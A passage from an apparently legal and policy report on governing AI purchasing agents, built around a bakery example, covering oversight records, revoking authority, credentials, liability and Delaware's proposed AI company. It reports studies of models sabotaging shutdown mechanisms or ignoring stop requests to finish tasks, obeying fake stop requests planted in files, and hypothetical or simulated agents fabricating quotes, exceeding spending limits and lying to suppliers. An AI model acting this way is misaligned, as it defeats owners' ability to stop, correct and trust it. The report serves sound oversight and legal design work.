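The last column assumes the test rates would hold in a real business, which they may not, since Gray Swan designed the scenarios to measure cheating. The differences between models are still large enough to affect how closely the owner should check the work. They are also a reason to record the model's version with each order, because a vendor could switch to a cheaper, less reliable model without the bakery noticing.

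A bakery's agent, told to collect quotes from three flour mills, might cheat by collecting one and making up the other two. Its written reasoning might not reveal this, but the platform's log would contain no messages from the other two mills. Records of acts can therefore expose some false explanations. They are less useful when every recorded act is genuine and only the motive is in doubt, as when the agent asks all three mills for quotes but describes its preferred mill's flour more favourably to the owner. To detect that, she would need to compare many purchases to see whether the same mill keeps winning without good reason. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability.

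### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues propose a single system for authority, approval and record-keeping, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Companies would enter each AI agent in an independent registry that ties it to an identified legal person. They would also attach a "smart legal instrument", a contract or policy that pairs ordinary wording with clauses that software can check.

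A program called a legal interlock would apply those clauses before each act that the instrument covers. It could allow the act, refuse it, send the question to the system that holds the agent's full legal record, or refer the question to a responsible person. The agent could not suppress a referral. If the agent created other agents to help with a task, each would need a registered credential no broader than that of the agent that created it.

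For the $4,900 order, the bakery's interlock and the miller's would each sign a statement giving the version of the contract it had applied, its decision and a fingerprint of the exchange. Software would compare the statements and record any mismatch against both companies, so neither would have to trust the other's log. This check would normally happen after the order, so it could not stop a bad purchase. For more serious acts, the companies could require several interlocks to agree first. The paper compares this to a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. Except in an emergency, a commander's half of the tally had to match the ruler's half before he could mobilise fifty or more armoured troops.

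The proposal also tries to limit approval fatigue. The instrument would set how often the agent could refer questions to a person, and too many referrals would reduce the agent's scope or require a second approver. The system would record the name of the person who gave each approval, so the bakery could identify anyone who approved requests without reading them. That would not make people read more carefully, and Blycha and colleagues accept that the architecture does not control how well a person reviews a request.

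The system would also be expensive to set up. Someone would have to run the registries, lawyers and programmers would have to draft the clauses, and legislators would have to decide which agents must register. Blycha and colleagues want the operators that hold the records to owe a court or regulator duties of accuracy and confidentiality that the parties could not waive by contract. An unregistered agent would escape the controls unless banks and other businesses refused to deal with it. The researchers still plan to run simulations to measure how much their safeguards would reduce unlawful acts.

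The bakery and the miller could start comparing records now, without a registry. Their supply agreement could require each to send the other a signed list of orders every Friday and to report any difference within three days. If the agent ordered flour through a channel the bakery's platform did not log, the order would appear on the miller's list but not on the bakery's.

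## Withdrawing the authority

If a miller's weekly list shows an order that the bakery never wanted, the owner may decide to withdraw the agent's authority. She must then end it in law, stop the software and tell the suppliers who may still rely on the agent's authority. Any of these steps can fail even if she does the other two properly.

She might shut the software down and tell every supplier but leave the written grant in force. If an employee restarts the software in November, it will still have authority to buy. She might instead withdraw the grant and write to all her suppliers, but a copy of the software might keep running on the vendor's servers and spend the bakery's money at a shop she has never heard of. Or she might withdraw the grant and shut the software down but forget to tell the miller, who then ships flour for an order that was waiting in a mail queue.

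Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* that control over an AI agent is divided among many actors, so a stop at one point may leave it running elsewhere. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm involving AI. The models found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where someone could in principle have stopped an agentic system, they usually lacked the technical means, not the legal authority.

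### How authority ends in law

Desai and Riedl describe the ability to end the relationship as a powerful part of managing a human agent. The threat of dismissal does not deter software, so revoking an AI agent's authority can only prevent further harm.

Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal can revoke authority regardless of what the parties agreed, but breaking the agreement can still be costly. If the bakery has a 12-month contract with a software vendor, it can withdraw the agent's authority in the second month but may owe the remaining fees.

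A revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. A bakery's human buyer has notice once she reads the owner's message, but it is unclear what would count as notice to software. A statute could treat the software as having notice once the bakery records the withdrawal in the system that checks the agent's orders. If the law instead treats the software as a tool, there is no authority to revoke. The owner stops using the software, and the bakery is responsible for whatever it sends until it stops.

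Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. It ends only when the counterparty can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. In *Sherman, Taff and Bangert, P.C. v. Clark Equipment Company*, an in-house lawyer named David Field had for years hired a law firm to defend Clark Equipment in lawsuits over its forklifts. In 1992, the company moved its forklift business into a subsidiary, and Field moved with it. Nobody told the firm. Its lawyer noticed Field's new letterhead but attached no importance to it, and took on three more cases. In 2004, a Missouri appeals court held Clark Equipment liable for more than $96,000 in fees and interest, because a principal must tell those who have dealt with its agent that the agency has ended.

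A principal should also be able to prove that it gave notice. In *Rice-Stix* (Arkansas Courts, 1942), a shop owner and a supplier disagreed about whether the owner had told the supplier that his manager no longer bought goods for him. The court left the question to a jury. The bakery can avoid such a dispute by asking each supplier to confirm that it received the notice.

### The order at 11:30

Suppose the bakery introduced its AI agent to the miller in September, and the miller has filled the agent's orders ever since. One day in October:

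- **10:00** The owner revokes the agent's authority.
- **11:30** The agent, still running, orders $3,000 of flour, and the miller accepts at once.
- **14:00** The miller learns of the revocation.

The order binds the bakery. The agent had no actual authority after 10:00, but it still had apparent authority, because the bakery had presented the agent as its buyer and the miller had no reason to think this had changed. The tool view gives the same result, since the bakery's own software sent the order. The news at 14:00 does not undo a contract the miller made at 11:30.

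Small changes in the facts could change the result:

| Changed fact | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The miller reads the notice at 11:00 | The order does not bind the bakery |
| The miller does not accept the order until 14:30 | No contract, because the miller then knows that the agent had no authority |
| The order is for $6,000, and the miller knows of the $5,000 cap | The order does not bind the bakery |
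| The seller has never dealt with the bakery or heard of its agent | No contract under agency law, but probably a contract on the tool view |
| The miller accepted the order at 09:30 and ships it at 15:00 | The order binds the bakery, because the agent still had authority at 09:30 |

The result for the $6,000 order follows from a limit on the duty to give notice. The duty protects only people who rely on authority the agent once had, as Chest of Books' *Necessity Of Notice Of Termination Of Agent's Authority* explains.

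The result is less certain if the bakery e-mails the miller at 10:05 and nobody opens the message before 11:30. The 2010 text of the California Code protects anyone who deals with an agent in good faith without "actual knowledge" of the revocation, which would favour the miller. Under the American Law Institute's test, the miller's belief that the agent still had authority must be reasonable, so a court might ask why a business that takes orders by e-mail had not read its e-mail for 85 minutes. Telephoning as well would be safer for the owner.

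Even when the order binds the bakery, acting quickly can reduce the cost. If the owner refuses the $3,000 flour order before the lorry leaves and the miller resells the flour for $2,700, the miller can ordinarily claim only the $300 difference and its expenses.

### Whether AI agents stop when told to

The 11:30 order would not have happened if the software had stopped at 10:00. Theorists have long argued that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, and some experiments have found AI systems doing so. Perez describes more than 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke resistance, so the results show that models can resist shutdown but don't measure how often they do so at work.

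The best current evidence on more ordinary tasks comes from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents at work, mostly on programming, and recorded how seven models responded in 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in about 1% to 4% of tests, depending on the type of task, although one small open model reached almost 12% on one type. Some carried on after confirming that the request was genuine, often to finish the task first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now offer newer models than those in the study.

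The models complied much less often when they could not check who had sent the request. The small model's failure rate on the same type of task rose to nearly half, and Anthropic's Fable 5 went from complying every time to failing 23% of the time. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read. The models that obeyed genuine requests most readily tended to obey the fake ones too. A dishonest competitor could therefore halt the bakery's purchasing with a fake request, so the owner should sign her stop requests and give the agent a way to check them.

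A 1% failure rate is low, but the owner is most likely to need the stop command when something has already gone wrong. Because the model can act only through ordinary software, she can also stop the agent by cancelling that software's credentials or closing its account. As Perez points out, this works whatever the model writes.

That software has to work too. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used toolkits for building AI agents and found that the pause, cancel and timeout controls did not fully work as implied in any of them. In five, a pause for human approval held back the action awaiting approval but let another action in the same step go ahead. An owner could reject a flour order, for example, and find that the agent had already e-mailed the miller to confirm it. When Khan ran live models in these toolkits, an action got through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs.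 Models doing realistic customer service tasks usually made one change at a time, which avoids the problem. A separate program that every action had to pass through prevented all the failures Khan had measured.

### Making credentials stop working

Each of the usual technical controls would have a different effect on the 11:30 order:

| Control | Effect on the order | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An end date of 31 December | None | It does not help with an early revocation |
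| A token that lasts 15 minutes | The agent's last token expires by 10:15 | Software may be able to renew it without asking anyone |
| A revocation list, which names cancelled credentials | The miller's system refuses the order | The miller must check an up-to-date list |
| A frozen payment card | The card company declines the payment | The bakery may still owe the price |

Blycha and colleagues explain that short-lived credentials matter because a counterparty that has not heard of a revocation can go on relying on a credential until it expires. The expiry time therefore sets the longest possible exposure. A 15-minute token keeps this short, but a 20-minute fault at the identity provider could then stop the bakery from ordering flour.

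Expiry protects the bakery only if someone or something decides whether to renew the token. If the software can renew it automatically, a chain of 15-minute tokens can last for years. Bucci and colleagues call the result "ghost execution", in which valid credentials continue to authorise acts after their purpose has ended. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes one safeguard, the heartbeat credential, which lapses unless the program or person above the agent regularly proves that they are still active.

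Cancelling a credential doesn't mean that every service will refuse it at once. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. It places a signed notice in a queue.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. That system checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway that controls access to a tool starts refusing the credential.
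6. None of the forbidden actions takes effect.

The researchers built a network in which two receiving systems each passed revocation notices to their own four gateways. When they cut the link between one system and its gateways, that system still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the revocation appeared to have worked. But its gateways did not receive the notice. Of the 225 attempted actions that the agent's old credential should no longer have allowed, 112 went through, compared with none when the link worked. The proportion was about half because the fault cut off half the gateways, so it does not estimate how often revocations fail in practice.

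A "delivered" message therefore doesn't prove that the bakery has cut the agent off. The bakery can check by sending each supplier and service a harmless request with the old credential and confirming that all of them refuse it.

These controls can also affect who has to pay. Blycha and colleagues argue that if the supply agreement requires the miller to check the agent's credential before accepting an order, a miller who ignores a failed check will find it hard to show that it relied on the credential reasonably. The agreement could also treat an entry on the revocation list as notice to the miller. Without such a clause, the miller might never have promised to look at the list.

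### Sub-agents, payments and self-executing code

An AI agent can start work that continues after the agent has stopped. In an example from Zhu and Wang's *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), a controller cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the program exit, but a message already in another company's queue can still turn an earlier reservation into a completed transaction. The bakery's agent might have scheduled an order for every Monday on a supplier's website, and the supplier would keep sending flour after the agent was gone.

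In Zhu and Wang's tests, a scheduled action still went ahead when the controller only cancelled the task or only stopped issuing new permissions. The action failed when the service that would carry it out also refused the old permission. The bakery therefore has to contact the companies that hold its scheduled orders.

A sub-agent may hold its own credential. If the bakery allowed its purchasing agent to appoint a fruit buyer, cancelling the purchasing agent's credential should also cancel the fruit buyer's. But a freight company's agent might work for both the bakery and a café. *VERA* (2026) proposes that an agent should stay active while any of its grants is still valid, even if they came from different organisations, and lose its access once none is. The freight agent could then keep booking lorries for the café but not for the bakery.

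Some payments are too far along to stop. In the UK and the EU, a customer generally cannot withdraw a payment order once the bank has received it, unless the payment is set for a later date. In the United States, a business usually needs its bank's agreement to cancel a transfer the bank has already accepted. Freezing a card may not block a purchase the card company has already approved. The bakery may then have to ask the supplier for a refund.

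Self-executing code is harder to stop. If the bakery has put $4,000 into a smart contract that pays when a delivery sensor records a pallet, revoking the agent's authority does not change the code. The money will go out unless the programmer included a way to pause or cancel the payment. If the agent gave a smart contract permission to draw stablecoins from the bakery's wallet, that permission can last until someone uses the wallet's key to revoke the permission. The owner should therefore keep her own copy of the key and not let the agent use code she cannot cancel.

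### What survives, and how to wind down

Revocation applies only to the future. If the agent ordered flour on Monday and the owner revoked its authority on Tuesday, the miller must still deliver the flour and the bakery must still pay for it. Any warranty that the flour is free of nuts also survives, as do promises such as keeping the miller's prices confidential. The software vendor may still hold the bakery's customer list and supplier passwords. The vendor's contract should require it to return or delete this data while preserving any records the bakery needs.

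Someone has to manage these obligations once the agent has stopped. In an emergency, the owner could follow this plan:

1. Freeze the card and block outgoing orders, since neither step depends on the agent's cooperation.
2. Withdraw the grant in writing, along with any earlier versions of it.
3. Telephone the suppliers, then confirm by e-mail and keep their replies.
4. Cancel the agent's credentials, those of its sub-agents and all scheduled orders.
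5. Save the logs before anyone deletes the software.
6. List the open orders, deliveries and disputes, and put an employee in charge of them.
7. Check that the old credentials no longer work.

The second step mentions earlier versions because a new document might not cancel an old one. Under the uniform power of attorney rules in the Colorado Code's *Termination of Power of Attorney or Agent's Authority* (2021), a new power revokes an earlier one only if it expressly does so. Those rules do not govern the bakery's grant, but the same problem could arise if the owner lowered the agent's cap to $2,000 in a second document and left the $5,000 version with the miller.

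A planned ending can be more gradual. Blycha and colleagues suggest narrowing an agent's authority when a sudden stop would cause large losses, with notice periods that the parties agree in advance. If the grant ends on 31 December, the agent could stop placing orders on 15 December and spend the last two weeks only arranging deliveries and reporting missing goods. The bakery would then have time to train a human buyer or set up a new agent. The owner should still stop a hijacked agent at once.

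### When the principal dies or loses capacity

All of this assumes that the owner can act. If the bakery is a company, the company is the principal, so the owner's death does not end the agent's authority, and the new management can withdraw it. The agent's authority ordinarily ends if the company begins to dissolve or a state suspends the company's powers.

If she trades in her own name, her death ends the agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of it, and software may never receive that notice. The termination also affects a supplier only once that supplier has notice. If she died on 1 October and nobody checked the agent, it could spend another $60,000 by 31 December without exceeding its caps, and her estate might have to pay suppliers who didn't know she had died.

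Loss of mental capacity raises the same problem. Blycha and colleagues cite *Drew v Nunn* (1879), in which an English court held a man liable for goods his wife bought on his credit after he lost his sanity. He had earlier presented her to the trader as having authority, and the trader did not know about his illness.

Durable powers of attorney, which families use to prepare for incapacity, offer some lessons for AI agents. The principal must plan while she still has capacity, and she can name a second person to take over if the first cannot act. The powers do not expire through age alone, and the Colorado Code allows an agent to use a ten-year-old power unless the document sets an end date. A family may want that for a daughter caring for her father, but it would be dangerous for software that can renew its own credentials.

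The bakery's owner cannot make the AI agent her attorney-in-fact under the uniform rules, but she can give her daughter a durable power of attorney that covers the business and includes authority to stop or replace the AI agent. The daughter will also need the passwords. That power ends when the owner dies, so her will should name an executor who knows about the AI agent.

Bucci and colleagues propose that software respond directly to the principal's condition. They distinguish principals who are available, temporarily away, impaired, unresponsive or permanently incapacitated. If the principal seemed impaired, the agent would follow her earlier instructions but not accept new ones. If she stopped responding, control would pass to someone she had chosen in advance. They leave open who should decide which condition applies. Software that inferred the condition from the principal's habits could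 lock her out while she was on holiday, or miss an illness that left her habits unchanged.

A timer avoids having software judge anyone's mental capacity. For example, if neither the owner nor her daughter had confirmed the grant for 14 days, the agent could buy only flour and yeast, and after 30 days it could stop buying altogether. The bakery might lose some sales while both were away, but the agent would not keep ordering indefinitely for someone who could no longer object.

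### Powers that the principal cannot revoke

A principal ordinarily cannot revoke a power given as security, such as a lender's power to sell the borrower's car. Chest of Books' *By Terms Of Original Agreement* explains that an interest in keeping the job is not enough to make a power irrevocable. A salesperson who expects to earn commission loses her authority when the principal dismisses her, though she can sue for damages if the dismissal was wrongful.

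An AI agent has no legal interests of its own for an irrevocable power to protect. This does not necessarily mean that its principal can always withdraw its authority, because the reasoning covers only the agent's own interests. A vendor also cannot make its purchasing agent's authority irrevocable just by writing the word into a contract, since the vendor's hope of earning more fees is only an interest in keeping the job.

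But the American Law Institute's definition also covers powers held for the benefit of "a third person". Suppose a bank lends the bakery $40,000 and receives an irrevocable power to collect 10% of the bakery's card takings until the loan is repaid. The bank has an AI agent collect the money every night. The bakery cannot revoke the power, even though the software has no interest in the money. The owner's death or loss of capacity would not necessarily end it either. The power ends when the bakery repays the loan, when collecting becomes illegal or impossible, or when the bank gives the power up.

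In this example, the bank holds the power and the software only carries it out. The bakery has a company to sue if the software collects 20% instead of 10%, and the bank can switch the software off. A statute that let software hold such a power directly would remove some of that protection. Under the present rules, a holder cannot surrender a power held for someone else's benefit without that person's consent, so the power would continue even if the agent stopped when the bakery told it to.

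Because an AI agent has no interests, it cannot keep authority for its own benefit, but its principal may still be unable to withdraw that authority. A statute on AI agents could protect principals by making every grant of authority to software revocable, and by requiring lenders to name a person or company as the holder of any power given as security. Until such a statute is passed, the bakery should check whether a vendor offering it credit has also taken a power over its accounts.

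## Who pays when the agent errs, and Delaware's proposed AI company

An AI agent has no assets of its own, so when it places a bad order or sends a false accusation, the loss falls on the victim, on the people and companies behind the agent, or on an insurer. Officials in Delaware have proposed a new kind of company, run by an AI agent, that would pay for the agent's mistakes with the company's own money.

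### The user, the business and the developer

A victim can seek compensation from the user who instructs the agent, the business that deploys it, or the developer who builds it. When the bakery's agent buys flour, the bakery is both the user and the deploying business. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada deployed the chatbot and the passenger was the user.

| Defendant | Why it might have to pay | What can stand in the way |
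|---|---|---|
| User | The agent's contract binds the user, or the user gave careless instructions | The user had no reason to expect the harm, or has little money |
| Deploying business | It presented the agent as its own, or was careless in choosing, limiting or monitoring it | The fault lay in software that it could not inspect |
| Developer | The product was defective, the design was careless, or the developer broke a promise to its customer | Its terms cap customers' claims, and victims struggle to prove the defect |

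Even a private user can face a large bill. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers that he could not pay, and they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

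Yao proposes that courts use the log of the user's exchange with the agent to find where the agent departed from the task the user authorised. If the user controls each step, the software is a tool, and the ordinary rules on defective products apply. If the user sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, Yao borrows the test for independent contractors, which depends on who controlled the means. If the agent changes its own goals without checking with anyone, Yao compares it to an employee on a frolic, meaning one who has left the employer's work for their own purposes. Yao would also apply strict product liability in that case, which suggests the developer would be liable. DeMott rejects the comparison with a frolic, so on her view the user would still be responsible.

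Heyneman set a goal and let the agent decide how to reach it. A court could read his instruction as covering a sponsorship or only meetings, and Yao would ask whether the agent had ever shown Heyneman the sponsorship plan. The bakery's written $5,000 cap would make it much easier to decide what its agent was authorized to do.

Yao would also hold developers to a "Reasonable Agent" standard. Their software should check its limits before acting, report uncertainty, check its plans against the facts as it works, and keep logs that investigators can use. A purchasing agent that accepted a $6,200 order without checking it against the cap would fail this standard, even if it had negotiated a good price.

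California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves solely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Yao points out that the law does not determine how to divide the loss among developers, modifiers and users.

Contracts often determine who pays when an agent errs. Suppose a bakery's agent falsely tells several cafés that a miller's flour contains rat poison, and the miller loses $300,000 in sales. If the miller wins that sum from the bakery, the bakery may want to recover it from its software vendor. But if the vendor's terms cap liability at twelve months' fees and the bakery pays $200 a month, the bakery can recover at most $2,400.

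The cap does not bind the miller, who never agreed to it. Suing the developer directly would still be hard, because American product liability law generally covers injuries and damaged property, not lost sales. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, but only individuals can claim under it.

It is reasonable for the bakery to pay the miller first. The bakery chose the agent, decided what the agent could send and profited from its work, while the miller had no way to protect itself. The developer should then repay the bakery for faults the bakery could not have found, because only the developer can correct them for every customer. The developer has even more reason to pay if it secretly steered the agent, as one of Lee's "shadow principals" might.

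### When there is nobody to sue

Suppose the bakery pays an online flour seller $4,900 and no flour arrives. The seller turns out to be an AI agent that runs on rented servers and took the payment in stablecoins. Whoever launched it used a false name and has vanished.

The economist Shruti Rajagopalan considers such cases in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. Rajagopalan separates them from cases where one firm builds and deploys an agent and cases where the developer and the deployer are different but known. In those, the victim at least has someone to sue. Where nobody can identify either, Rajagopalan argues, five legal doctrines all fail for the same reason:

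| Doctrine | Whom the bakery would need to find |
|---|---|
| Agency law | The agent's principal |
| Products liability | The software's maker or seller |
| Enterprise liability, which charges a business for losses its activities cause | The business |
| Negligence | Someone who failed to take reasonable care |
| Strict liability | Someone responsible for the activity, even if they took care |

Making the software a legal person would not solve this. Rajagopalan writes that it would supply "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation". The bakery could name the agent as the defendant in a lawsuit, but nobody would answer the claim, pay the judgment or switch the agent off.

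Rajagopalan supports this with two thousand years of legal history. The law has treated many things besides humans as persons, including Roman associations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. All of them have acted through human officeholders whom courts could find, question, prosecute and replace. In Indian law, for example, an idol can own temple land, but a human manages the land and goes to court over it.

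Rajagopalan's alternative has six layers, drawn from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and lorries. Applied to the bakery's agent, they could work like this:

| Layer | What it could require | Existing parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The bakery enters the agent and its own name in a register | Aircraft registers |
| Identification | The agent gives its registration number whenever it deals with someone | Drones that broadcast an identifier in flight |
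| Verification | Someone tests that the agent keeps to its limits before it trades | Certificates that an aircraft is fit to fly |
| Financial responsibility | The bakery proves that it has insurance or money to meet claims | The $750,000 of cover that American law requires of most large for-hire lorries |
| Lifecycle traceability | Records follow the agent through updates and changes of owner | Aircraft maintenance records |
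| Suspension | An authority can order the agent to stop | California's suspension of the company Cruise's driverless-car permits in 2023 |

Other writers want similar registers. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, lists registering and identifying autonomous agents among the legal foundations governments should build. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a register modelled partly on those for companies and securities. Werbach would also ensure that money is available for disputes when agents handle financial transactions or pose significant risks, so an agent that only compares flour prices could be exempt from this requirement.

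AI agents are harder to register than aircraft because they can copy themselves, split and merge. *How to Count AIs* distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which sets one AI agent apart from another. Thin identity is enough to make someone pay. If five copies of the purchasing agent place orders, the miller only needs to know that all five act for the bakery.

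A fraudster will not register, so the layers can affect the fake flour seller only if the bakery's bank or an online marketplace refuses sellers whose agents have no valid number. That could stop many frauds, but banks and marketplaces would have to police the register, and honest small businesses would have to pay for registration.

### Insurance or capital

A business can show financial responsibility by buying insurance or setting money aside. If the bakery wanted $1 million available for claims, it could tie up that much of its own money, or it might get the same amount of coverage from an insurance policy for a few thousand dollars a year. The insurer could also require spending caps and good logs before agreeing to cover the agent.

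Insurance has gaps, though. Insurers usually refuse to pay for the customer's own fraud. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI. The bakery should therefore ask for written confirmation that its policy covers what the agent does. Money set aside has no exclusions, but it cannot fully cover a claim larger than the fund. Delaware's proposal requires capital and leaves insurance optional.

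### How Delaware's AI company would work

In 2025, Delaware's legislators told the state's AI Commission to draft legislation by January 2026, according to Delaware News. The resulting draft, dated 2 June, is *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026). It would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, and confine it to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials can waive some state rules. Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the draft had still not reached the General Assembly as a bill on 19 November. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a $1,000 annual tax on each AIC.

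Suppose the bakery is a Delaware corporation and wants an AI agent to run a wholesale flour business. The bakery would apply to a committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice. If the committee approved, the bakery would form Flour AIC and become its only member, roughly its owner. The bakery would then designate the AI agent as manager.

The draft makes the manager "an agent of the AIC". If it became law, DeMott's objection to software as a legal agent would not apply to Flour AIC. The AI agent would run the business day to day, but people would keep several important tasks:

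| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Buying, selling and other daily business | The AI agent |
| Starting a lawsuit in the company's name | Only the member |
| Signing documents filed with the state | The member, or an agent with authority to sign for it |
| Receiving legal papers | A registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware |
| Replacing or retraining the AI agent | The member |
| Running the company if it has no AI agent | The member, who must designate a new one within 30 days |

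The company's founding document must state its purpose in reasonable detail, such as "buying flour and selling it to cafés and shops in Delaware". The company has power to act only within that purpose. It can have any lawful purpose except banking, so the draft does not rule out dangerous businesses. A Spotlight Delaware reporter asked the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AI company could run a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough" and replied that he did not believe a company would do that. Federal nuclear licensing would still apply, because the committee can waive only Delaware's rules.

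Flour AIC, not the AI agent, would hold all the business's rights and owe all its debts. The operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, would bind the agent, but only the company and the member could enforce it. The member could also change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training" without its consent. The Next Web's title, *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, is misleading because the legal identity would belong to the company.

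**Knowledge and intent.** The draft presumes that the AI agent and the company know any fact that the agent has, keeps or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. This broad version of imputed knowledge could make a bakery responsible for knowing about an old news story about almonds at a mill. The draft also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. These presumptions would help a miller who mistakenly offered flour at $4 a sack instead of $40. Under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, the miller might have to prove what a programmer knew, but under the draft it could rely on what the agent could work out. The draft does not state what evidence would rebut either presumption.

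The manager and the member must each document every action they take in a signed record. The member must keep business records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox, but a miller usually has four years to sue, so the evidence could be gone while the miller can still sue.

Whoever signs a state filing affirms under penalty of perjury that it is accurate. The provision that lets an agent sign for the member does not expressly require that agent to be human. The drafters should add the word "human", because the threat of prosecution does not deter software.

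Before dealing with anyone, Flour AIC must disclose the bakery's name and contact details and its own registration number. It must explain that the test is temporary and when it should end, that the law limits the participants' liability, that the state does not endorse the business, and where to complain. It must also warn that anyone who deals with it accepts the Delaware Court of Chancery as the only court for disputes. That court decides cases without a jury, and a small mill in Ohio might find suing there expensive.

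**Customers.** The draft allows tests only with counterparties, which must be entities rather than individuals. Flour AIC could sell to a café that was a company, but not to someone buying flour for home. Quinn introduces the proposal with Luna's shop in San Francisco, but a shop that sells to passers-by would not fit Delaware's programme. The applicant must also be an entity, although the draft's definition of a member includes individuals.

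The member can dissolve the company at any time. A creditor, the Attorney General or the Secretary of State can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve it for cause, such as having too little capital. The Secretary, who administers the programme, can also suspend a participant and order the company dissolved without going to court. Applicants must swear that they can switch the AI agent off, but the draft does not require them to prove it in a test.

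Under Delaware's draft bill, each test must finish within 24 months of registration. The programme lasts 30 months and starts up to six months after the bill becomes law. The whole Act expires 36 months after the bill becomes law. If that happened on 1 July 2027 and the programme started six months later, both the programme and the Act would end on 1 July 2030. A company registered in January 2029 would then have at most 18 months for its test, instead of 24. The draft does not explain what would happen to companies that still existed when the Act expired.

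### The capital test

The Secretary of State would set the minimum capital. A company is adequately capitalised if it can continue in business, has enough capital for its kind of business, and can pay its debts as they fall due. Its cash and similar assets must at least equal the minimum, and its total assets must exceed its liabilities plus the minimum.

Suppose that the minimum is $250,000 and that Flour AIC has assets of $600,000, including $260,000 in cash, and liabilities of $300,000. The AI agent then signs a contract that adds $100,000 of liability and brings in nothing of value:

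| | Before the contract | After the contract | After the member adds $50,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $600,000 | $600,000 | $650,001 |
| Liabilities | $300,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Liabilities plus minimum capital | $550,000 | $650,000 | $650,000 |
| Result | Passes by $50,000 | Falls $50,000 short | Passes by $1 |

The bakery must add more than $50,000, because the company's assets must exceed the required total. Paying the $100,000 debt would then reduce the company's cash from $310,001 to $210,001. The company would still pass the test for total assets, but it would need another $39,999 in cash, either from the bakery or from selling stock.

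If the bakery refused to contribute, a creditor could enforce the duty on the company's behalf. This gives creditors unusually strong protection, because the owner of an ordinary limited liability company (LLC) generally has no duty to add money when the business does badly.

The draft does not specify how far that duty goes. Suppose contaminated flour injures someone, who wins a $2 million judgment. Flour AIC's liabilities would rise from $300,000 to $2.3 million, and the bakery would have to add more than $1.95 million for the company to pass the test again. The bakery would then get little benefit from limited liability. But another provision protects a member from company debts, "by way of contribution or otherwise", for which it would be liable only because it is a member. A court would have to reconcile the two provisions and decide whether the bakery could end the duty by dissolving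 the company. The drafters should settle these questions before anyone debates whether the protection is too generous.

### When the member loses protection

The member is ordinarily not liable for the company's debts. A victim also cannot hold the member liable merely by arguing that the company was the member's instrument or agent, but this second protection applies only if the company had adequate capital when it acted.

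Even when the company has enough capital, the member is liable if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it caused or allowed the company to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the statement of purpose. If Flour AIC's agent began trading cryptocurrency and the bakery ignored the weekly reports, the bakery could have to pay the losses.

The draft's definition of "wilful" covers violations by someone who "should have known" that the law prohibited such conduct, so it is broader than the "deliberate crime" that The Next Web describes. But the draft does not make the member personally liable for every fraud by the AI agent. If Flour AIC's agent lied to suppliers, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Andon Labs' simulation, the presumption of intent would help the suppliers sue the company. To hold the bakery liable, they would still have to show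 that it had used the company to commit the fraud.

Several published accounts differ from the text:

| Claim | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| An AIC can sue "at the agent's direction", according to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* | Only the member can start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights |
| The member's protection has exceptions for too little capital, fraud and wilful violations, according to the same article | It also has an exception for business outside the statement of purpose |
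| A contract binds the company only if a compliance system proves the agent's authority, according to The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* | The draft has no such rule, and ordinary agency law fills the gap |
| The member's protection depends on keeping logs and making disclosures, according to the same newsletter | Neither is a condition of the protection, although officials can suspend a company that breaks these duties |

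A member who knowingly left out the disclosures could still be using the company for a wilful violation of law. The newsletter describes the statute incorrectly, but its advice to keep good records is sensible.

### The case for the bill

John Nay, founder of the AI compliance software company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argue that a ban on companies run by AI would not work. They say autonomous commerce is already possible and would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. In their view, a recognised company would give victims a defendant with money and let officials observe the agent and shut it down. They add that people also objected to the modern corporation and the public benefit corporation before those forms became common.

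The draft includes much of what Rajagopalan wants: registration, a named member, capital, records and a power of suspension. It is weaker on verification, because applicants describe how they will test the agent but need not pass an independent test before trading.

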